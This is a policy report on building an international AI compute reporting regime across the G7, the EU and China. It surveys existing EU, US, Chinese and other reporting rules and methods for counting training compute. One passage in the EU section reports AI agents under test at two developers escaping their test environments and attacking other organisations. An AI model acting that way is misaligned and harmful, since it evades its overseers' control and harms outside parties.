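# Designing an international AI compute reporting regime for the G7, the EU and China

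## What compute reporting is and what it is for

An AI compute reporting regime is a set of rules under which companies tell governments how much AI computing power they hold, where it is located and what large jobs they run on it. Governments then share some of that information with each other. The companies are AI developers, the cloud firms that rent computing power to them, and data centre owners. Several governments already require some of this reporting domestically. As of December 2026, no joint regime covers the G7, the EU and China, though researchers have published proposals for many of its parts.

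### Compute, chips and training runs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, or the hardware that supplies it. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a machine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, points out that an agreement can set its threshold in either measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a two followed by 25 zeros), ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

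AI chips are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, estimates that they made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a regime confined to them would leave out games consoles and small academic clusters. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same speed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). On its page *AI chips*, Epoch AI has since put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

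A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. For the largest models, it takes months and uses a large part of the developer's hardware. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Each answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but models produce billions of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most AI compute goes to inference. Its evidence was already a few years old (Amazon's cloud business had put inference at 90% of its own workload), but data on newer hardware also suggest that inference is a large use of compute. Epoch AI finds that capacity for agentic inference, where models work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year when overall capacity grew 2.6 times. A government that asks only about training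 runs will therefore miss much of what AI chips are used for.

### What companies can report

A reporting rule can require information about chips, facilities, training runs or the customers of compute providers (companies that rent out computing power). Information about one of these may not cover the others, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it.

Registers of chips and facilities can miss the developers that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owned very little of its compute as of early 2026 and rented most of it from Amazon and Google. A register of chips would list the rented hardware under Amazon and Google. A register of facilities would add the addresses, some of them perhaps abroad, since American cloud companies commonly build outside the United States. Anthropic's name would appear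 in neither register. Regulators would see it only if Anthropic declared its own training runs, or if Amazon and Google declared their large customers.

Each kind of report has a published proposal or a precedent. For chips, Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers record every transfer of a high-end chip, so that an auditor can see where one has gone missing. For facilities and training runs, the American Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to declare the location and total power of large clusters and to notify the government of very large training runs. A new administration revoked it in January 2025. For customers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the American export-control agency or to accredited auditors,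 backed by billing and utilisation records. Providers already hold such records because they bill by the chip-hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to argue that compute providers should have legal obligations of their own in AI regulation.

The four reports also differ in how many companies have to file them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip reports from these five companies would cover most of the hardware but reveal little about its use. Declarations from the best-known developers would also reveal little about its use. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at that date. Google and Meta account for a good part of the rest.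 They train large models on their own hardware, but they also use compute for search, advertising and, in Google's case, outside customers.

### Why compute is a workable thing to report

Sastry and colleagues make the usual case for governing AI through its hardware. They observe that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models, and that developers have responded by using more of it. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Data, algorithms and trained models also matter, but they are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Compute differs from them in four properties.

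AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a large building that needs permits and a grid connection. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about such sites. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States. Sastry and colleagues note that detection has limits. An owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial plant, most large data centres do ordinary computing, and finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

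Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a government can stop its sale. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and each has a known speed. It also has few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each of the sensitive goods on the export-control list has between 6 and 59.

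Reporting depends mostly on compute being quantifiable. A declaration gives a number, a name and a place, and two governments can compare numbers only if both count the same thing. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also links reporting to quantifiability. Chips are easy to count, but most thresholds refer to training runs, and Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that methods for measuring a training run's compute are not yet fully standardised.

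Detectability gives a company some reason to declare honestly, because a government that can see a 100-megawatt building will ask about it. Supplier concentration keeps the number of filers small and provides a second set of records, since the seller's record of a delivery should match the buyer's declaration. Excludability does little for reporting itself, but it matters when a government wants to withhold chips from someone, whether as a limit or as a penalty for failing to report.

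The strength of this argument is disputed. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. On that evidence, compute is being reported but not yet verified. Ansari also warns that the opportunity created by the concentration of suppliers is shrinking. Chinese production has not yet reduced it much, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even good reporting will miss some risks, because some narrow models, in biology for instance, can be dangerous with little compute.

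### What the reports are for

A company that reports a very large training run has met its duty and may carry on with the run, so reporting has an effect only through what governments do with the information. They could want it to catch companies that escape domestic rules by going abroad, to see early what others are building, or to prepare for later limits. A regime designed for one of these purposes would serve the others badly.

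At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that an international reporting regime would expose developers who spread the training of a system over several compute providers and across borders to escape scrutiny, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Suppose Canada, Ireland and Japan each require a report above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. It does a third of the work with a provider in each country, one after the other, and does not disclose the total. Each provider sees only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has nothing to report. The run can be detected only if providers report well below the threshold and identify the customer in the same way, and somebody adds the three figures together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*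 similarly concludes that its audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information, because restricted customers could spread their work over several clouds at once.

This purpose calls for detailed data about named customers, which companies and governments are least willing to share. Trager acknowledged this and suggested that providers report only metadata where possible (how much compute was used, when and for whom, but nothing about the content of the work). He also accepted that national security might require exceptions, and the regime will not catch customers who can claim one.

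Seeing early what others are building requires far less detail. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them beforehand. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same imbalance, in which developers hold the up-to-date information needed to manage the risks. The problem is worse between states. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted AI computing capacity by country, but they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque, and they left China out of the chart of planned expansion.

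Bad estimates of a rival's capabilities can be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken figures for Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more of its own. Sharing national compute totals and a list of large facilities under construction would help considerably to prevent a repeat, and governments could do this without sharing customers' names. The figures would have to be recent, however. If capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, a count that is twelve months old covers less than 40% of what now exists. Accurate information also may not ease competition. Sastry and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on cases in which sharing information intensifies it. For example, a government that learns how far behind it is might double its budget.

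The third use of compute reporting, as a base for later limits, has been part of the idea from early on. In evidence to a British review of computing policy, GovAI (2023) recommended that companies report training runs above a very high threshold, "or possibly in the future apply for a license" for them. Belfield describes a longer progression, in which notification of a planned run is followed by a risk assessment and eventually by approval from a regulator, while reports on data centres lead to audits and then inspections. To support later limits, reports must be complete and their definitions must stay the same for years, because a limit on compute can't be enforced unless the compute has been properly counted. *How to Catch a GPU* sets out a strict version of this requirement, under which all compute above the threshold must be verified as not being used to break the agreement.

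The prospect of limits also affects what governments report. A government that expects a cap will be tempted to declare too little compute so that it can keep a reserve, or too much if it expects each country's cap to be a percentage of what that country has declared. Both temptations are much weaker when the parties want only to know each other's capacity, which is a reason to settle the purpose of reporting before drafting the form.

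### Who would take part

The parties to the joint regime would be the seven G7 states (the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy), the European Union and China. France, Germany and Italy are also EU members bound by EU law, including the AI Act, so they cannot simply negotiate their own reporting rules where the EU has already legislated. The EU's 24 other members bring the total to 32 states. According to Belfield's September 2024 list, all seven G7 states and the EU's AI Office belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, but China did not.

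The hardware is even less evenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two countries alone would cover about four-fifths of it. The remaining 18% is divided among Japan, Canada, Britain, the EU and the rest of the world.

Those outside countries matter more than their share suggests, because a company would go there to avoid the rules. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, names Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the states that based their AI plans on access to more compute. It describes Malaysia as having been on course to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth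 of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would have an obvious reason not to declare them. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese customers may generally rent compute abroad under current American export rules, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on end use.

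A joint regime could cover part of this hardware by basing the reporting duty on the company instead of the territory. An American or Chinese cloud firm would then report its data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi as it reports the ones at home. Locally owned data centres would stay hidden unless the host governments joined or chip makers reported the sales.

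## What companies must already report in the G7, the EU and China

AI companies already report to public authorities in the EU, California and China. Rules can use compute to decide who must report, as California does with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or they can require companies to report their compute. A joint regime needs compute figures, but most existing rules do only the first or neither, and require companies to report on safety practices, content or energy instead. The US federal government came closest to collecting figures for both training runs and hardware, but it abandoned the attempt in January 2025.

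### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently do a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and models usually fall into that category because of their training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 would have exceeded this threshold.

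The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The earlier trigger applies because large training runs need so much planning and reserved hardware that a provider can know before training ends whether its model will meet the threshold (Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). If a developer reserves chips in March for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will finish in August, its notification is, on a plain reading, due in March or early April.

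The notification must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving an estimate of its training compute. The provider may argue in the same filing that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which gives it some recourse against providers that fail to notify. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the Act does not require the list to give each model's compute.

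Model providers file through an online platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents they submit there, including notifications, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents and safety frameworks. These documents all come from model providers, so a cloud company that rents out 50,000 chips but trains no model of its own has nothing to file there.

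The Commission can also obtain compute figures for general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XI of the Act requires technical documentation to state the computational resources used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy figure may calculate it from the compute, as the German network regulator explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. All other providers must keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can thus learn the training compute of almost any commercial model on the European market, one request at a time, but it does not have to add up the figures.

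These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) counts the duties on general-purpose models among those that already apply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for failing to supply requested information properly.

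The AI Office used its powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By this description, neither set was about compute. The AI Office still seems to expect providers to have checked whether they exceed the threshold, since Mätzler lists a check of the systemic-risk criteria among the preparations the requests assumed.

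The next round of questions concerned incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon in November that both companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.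 Compute is easier to measure than the behaviour of agents, so companies should at least know their own figures, but the AI Office would depend on them just as much to report those figures.

The Act also has a gap that matters for compute, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying argues that this leaves it unclear whether the duties cover an unreleased model, however risky. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That may work for a company that also sells the model or a closely related one. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and keeps it for its own researchers has a better argument that it doesn't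 have to notify the Commission, because recital 97 of the Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Such a model might be among the most important for other governments to know about.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a delegated regulation of 2024 require owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on their size, electricity and water use, and server and storage capacity. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The threshold corresponds to about 400 H100s, so every large AI cluster is well above it. The resulting register could hold compute data, but it lacks the most useful entry, a count of AI chips, and its measure of server capacity comes from a benchmark for ordinary processors.

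### The United States

The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Ansari notes that the threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second combined with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That computing capacity corresponds to roughly 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format used to count operations.

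The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make such reporting routine. According to Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), the rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The proposal raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second.

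Reports were due every quarter, and a company with something to report in one quarter also had to file for the next seven. A company that trained a large model in the first quarter of 2025 would have filed every quarter until the end of 2026, even if it trained nothing else. After each report, BIS could send questions about who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how the company protected them, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The duty depended on the company's nationality, not on where its hardware was, so an American firm's cluster in Malaysia would apparently have counted.

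President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. (Ansari names Executive Order 14179, which followed three days later and required agencies to review what they had done under the old order.) BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and the proposal went no further. A related proposal of January 2024, requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, had not become final either. Ansari concludes that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. That seems too generous, because the quarterly system never ran. BIS produced usable definitions and a draft routine, and it tested its questions once. But nobody knows how companies would have counted their operations by the eighth quarterly filing, or whether BIS could have used the answers.

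No general federal duty to report training runs or clusters appears to have replaced the order, apart from export controls such as the chip rule of November 2026. States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes counts towards that threshold. Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu, sees this cumulative count as a sign that American states are moving regulation from the finished product towards the training process.

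California places the heaviest reporting requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. None of these documents has to state how much compute a model used, and the requirements don't increase with compute above the threshold.

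However, the quarterly summary covers unreleased models, which the European rules may miss. A Californian official could learn from it that a company is running a powerful unreleased model in-house, if the company considers the model relevant to catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 explicitly regulates development as well as deployment, according to Huxiu, and adds an annual third-party audit. Illinois laws ordinarily take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so SB 315 probably won't take effect before 2027. Huxiu also notes that deployment still triggers the core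 disclosure duties in these state laws. Auditors might well look at compute records to establish who is covered, but only as a side effect of the audit.

These state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order does not itself suspend any state law, which would take a court, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. In Congress, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would require developers above 10²⁶ operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes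 it first. Of the two federal proposals, the reporting standard is more relevant to a joint regime, because an American delegation can promise reports only if a federal body receives them, and California's Office of Emergency Services cannot represent the United States in an exchange with Beijing.

### China

China has the broadest filing system of the three, but it has the least to do with compute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs an algorithm registry under provisions in force since March 2022. A company must file within ten working days of launching a service if its recommendation algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which covers most services that show or generate content for a wide audience. The company submits its name, the service type, the field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment and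 a text for publication. In January 2023, rules on synthetic content extended the registry to companies that generate images, sound, video or text.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services meet the same public-opinion test to pass a security assessment and file their algorithm. In practice, a company files with the provincial branch of the CAC and then with the national office before it opens its own chatbot to the public. The file contains a security assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC publishes the names of approved services, and 302 had completed the filing by the end of 2024. The American proposal would have covered at most 15 companies, while the Chinese filing covers hundreds, most of them with models far below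 any threshold that Western governments have considered.

None of these three sets of rules contains a compute threshold. A model offered to the public needs a filing whatever its size. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an unreleased Chinese model needs no filing, however large, much as an unreleased European one may escape the AI Act. The Measures mention computing power only to encourage companies to share it. Under Article 19, providers inspected by regulators must explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, but the article does not mention compute.

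The application form may require more than the published rules do. Chinese guides to the procedure list "training compute resources" (训练算力资源) among the entries on model development, alongside training data and architecture. If provincial offices enforce that entry, the CAC holds some description of the hardware behind hundreds of Chinese models, whereas the EU receives comparable information only on request. The CAC has not published these entries, so it is hard to tell whether they contain FLOP, chip counts or only the name of a cloud provider.

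China has also considered a threshold. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2024, recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold". The framework is not binding and gives no number, but it provides some precedent for a compute-based trigger in China.

Chinese ministries count computing centres for industrial policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes national totals of server racks and what it calls intelligent computing power. For June 2025 it reported 10.85 million standard racks and 788 exaFLOP per second of 16-bit computing power, the latter equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply about two million H100-equivalents for all of China by the end of that year. Half a year of growth explains part of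 the difference. The rest could come from chips missing from official statistics, including smuggled ones, or from different counting methods. MIIT's published total does not identify owners, so outsiders cannot trace the discrepancy, and a joint regime that exchanged only national totals would have the same problem.

MIIT's May 2025 action plan on linking up computing power comes closer to creating a register. It aims to give public computing resources standard identifiers by 2026, so that customers can find and use spare capacity across the country. The purpose is efficiency, but the system could also help officials count chips. It would not cover the private clusters of companies that do not offer capacity to others.

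Investment approvals are another source of records. China's energy-conservation review applies to construction projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, among other criteria. This is an average load of about 570 kilowatts, close to the 500 kilowatts above which European data centres must report. The Chinese threshold is based on expected electricity use, including cooling, while the European one is based on installed equipment. Even so, authorities in both places have records on practically every data centre large enough to matter for AI, although they did not collect them with AI in mind. The Chinese review happens only once, before construction, so it cannot show which chips the owner installs later.

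### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties and no compute threshold. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, and Ansari points out that nobody has settled how to check compliance if a developer stops cooperating. As introduced in November 2025, the British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have a regulator oversee the security of data centres of 1 megawatt or more (10 megawatts or more if a company runs one only for itself). Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving a voluntary 2023 code for developers of advanced generative systems.

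*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one of them. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Reporting duties mostly used channels that governments had built for other purposes, as European and Chinese data-centre reports do. Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada would therefore each need new legislation, or at least new regulations, before they could compel the reports they had promised to share under a joint regime.

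### The G7's voluntary reports

The G7 already has a common reporting form, but it is voluntary. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which contains 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 7 February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for reporting on the code (*How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, 2025). Companies answer a standard questionnaire online, and the OECD publishes their answers and expects them to update their answers every year. The first round closed on 15 April 2025.

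Thirteen named companies pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu. The named companies did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The OECD's review of the first round, published in September 2025, drew on reports from 20 organisations, some of them small companies far from the frontier.

The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content. None of them covers the compute of a training run, the number of chips or the location of a cluster. The form would be a poor place to add such questions, because the answers are public and companies would give round numbers or decline. The G7 could reuse the administrative side. The OECD has agreed on one questionnaire with seven governments, tested it in a pilot phase and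 persuaded competing companies to fill it in. However, China is not part of the OECD or the G7 process, so the joint regime would need another host or a special arrangement for China.

### What governments collect and what is missing

The table shows the reporting rules as of December 2026. "Trigger only" means that the amount of compute determines who must report, but the report does not have to include it.

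| Jurisdiction | Models, services and incidents | Training compute | Data centres and chips | Cloud customers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notification of systemic-risk models; serious incidents. In force | Estimate in the notification above 10²⁵ FLOP; figure in the technical documentation of most other general-purpose models, on request. In force | Yearly energy and capacity data from 500 kW; no count of AI chips. In force | None |
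| US, federal | No general duty | Above 10²⁶ operations; revoked January 2025 | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; revoked January 2025 | Proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers; not final when the order fell |
| California | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incidents, summaries of internal-use risk. In force | Trigger only, 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
| New York | Safety frameworks and incidents. From January 2027 | Trigger only, 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
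| Illinois | Safety measures and yearly audit. Probably from 2027 | No routine compute report identified | None | None |
| China | Algorithm registry, generative-AI filing, cybersecurity incidents. In force | No threshold; the filing form reportedly has an entry for training compute | National statistics; energy review before construction. In force | None |
| Japan, UK, Canada | Mostly voluntary | None | No AI-specific register | None |
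| G7 Hiroshima framework | Public reports on risk management. Voluntary | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The EU, California and China all collect information about models or services that companies release to the public, and all three require reports of serious incidents. China's requirement comes from general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have required most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours. Incident reports from the three would be hard to combine. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California and the EU differ even in which categories of harm make an incident reportable, and that neither has a way to count together related incidents that are each too small to report.

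No party regularly collects figures on the number of AI chips by owner and location, the compute that one customer rents across several providers, or the share of capacity used for inference. No rule in force gives a government a full list of large training runs, because the Chinese filing does not cover models kept in-house and the EU notification may not either. None of these laws sets up a regular exchange of compute figures with another party.

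Data centres are therefore the closest thing to a shared starting point. The EU and China already hold energy records for large facilities, and the US federal government had a workable definition of a large cluster. Adding the number and type of AI chips at each site would turn those energy records into compute records. A common threshold for training runs will be harder to agree on, since the EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP, the American states use 10²⁶, and China has not set one.

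## Setting the thresholds and counting compute

A common threshold is useful only if American, European and Chinese developers would calculate the same figure for the same training run. Governments must therefore agree on how to count compute before they choose between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can calculate compute from the hardware or from the model, and the European Commission has published rules on what the total must include.

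### Two ways to count a training run

The hardware method multiplies four figures:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in the training of language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose the rest of the time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

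The model method requires no information about chips:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who knew the dates of the run could therefore check the formula against an estimate based on chips and training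 time.

The hardware method depends heavily on the assumed utilisation rate. A developer that assumes 40% when its chips achieved 55% will understate the run's compute by more than a quarter. The method also counts everything the chips did in that time, including work that the rules may exclude.

The model method overstates compute if it counts parameters that a model does not use for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which process each token with only a small part of the network. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and learns from 20 trillion tokens. The correct count uses the 50 billion active parameters and gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the European and the American threshold. Counting all 1 trillion would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates,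 because a large gap between them points to an error or an omission.

### What the Commission counts

Most of the disagreement about counting compute is over which work belongs to a model's training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

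| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Main training run (pre-training) and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
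| Training a larger model from which this one is distilled | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. On a plain reading, the compute for the failed attempts counts too, because they are part of the method. Failed research experiments are exempt because only the researchers learn from them.

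Experts have proposed other rules for which compute to count. In the GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They also argued that other companies fine-tune a released model so often that nobody could keep re-measuring it. A year later, Heim co-authored the Erben study, which recommends counting all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note that the revoked American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted at all.

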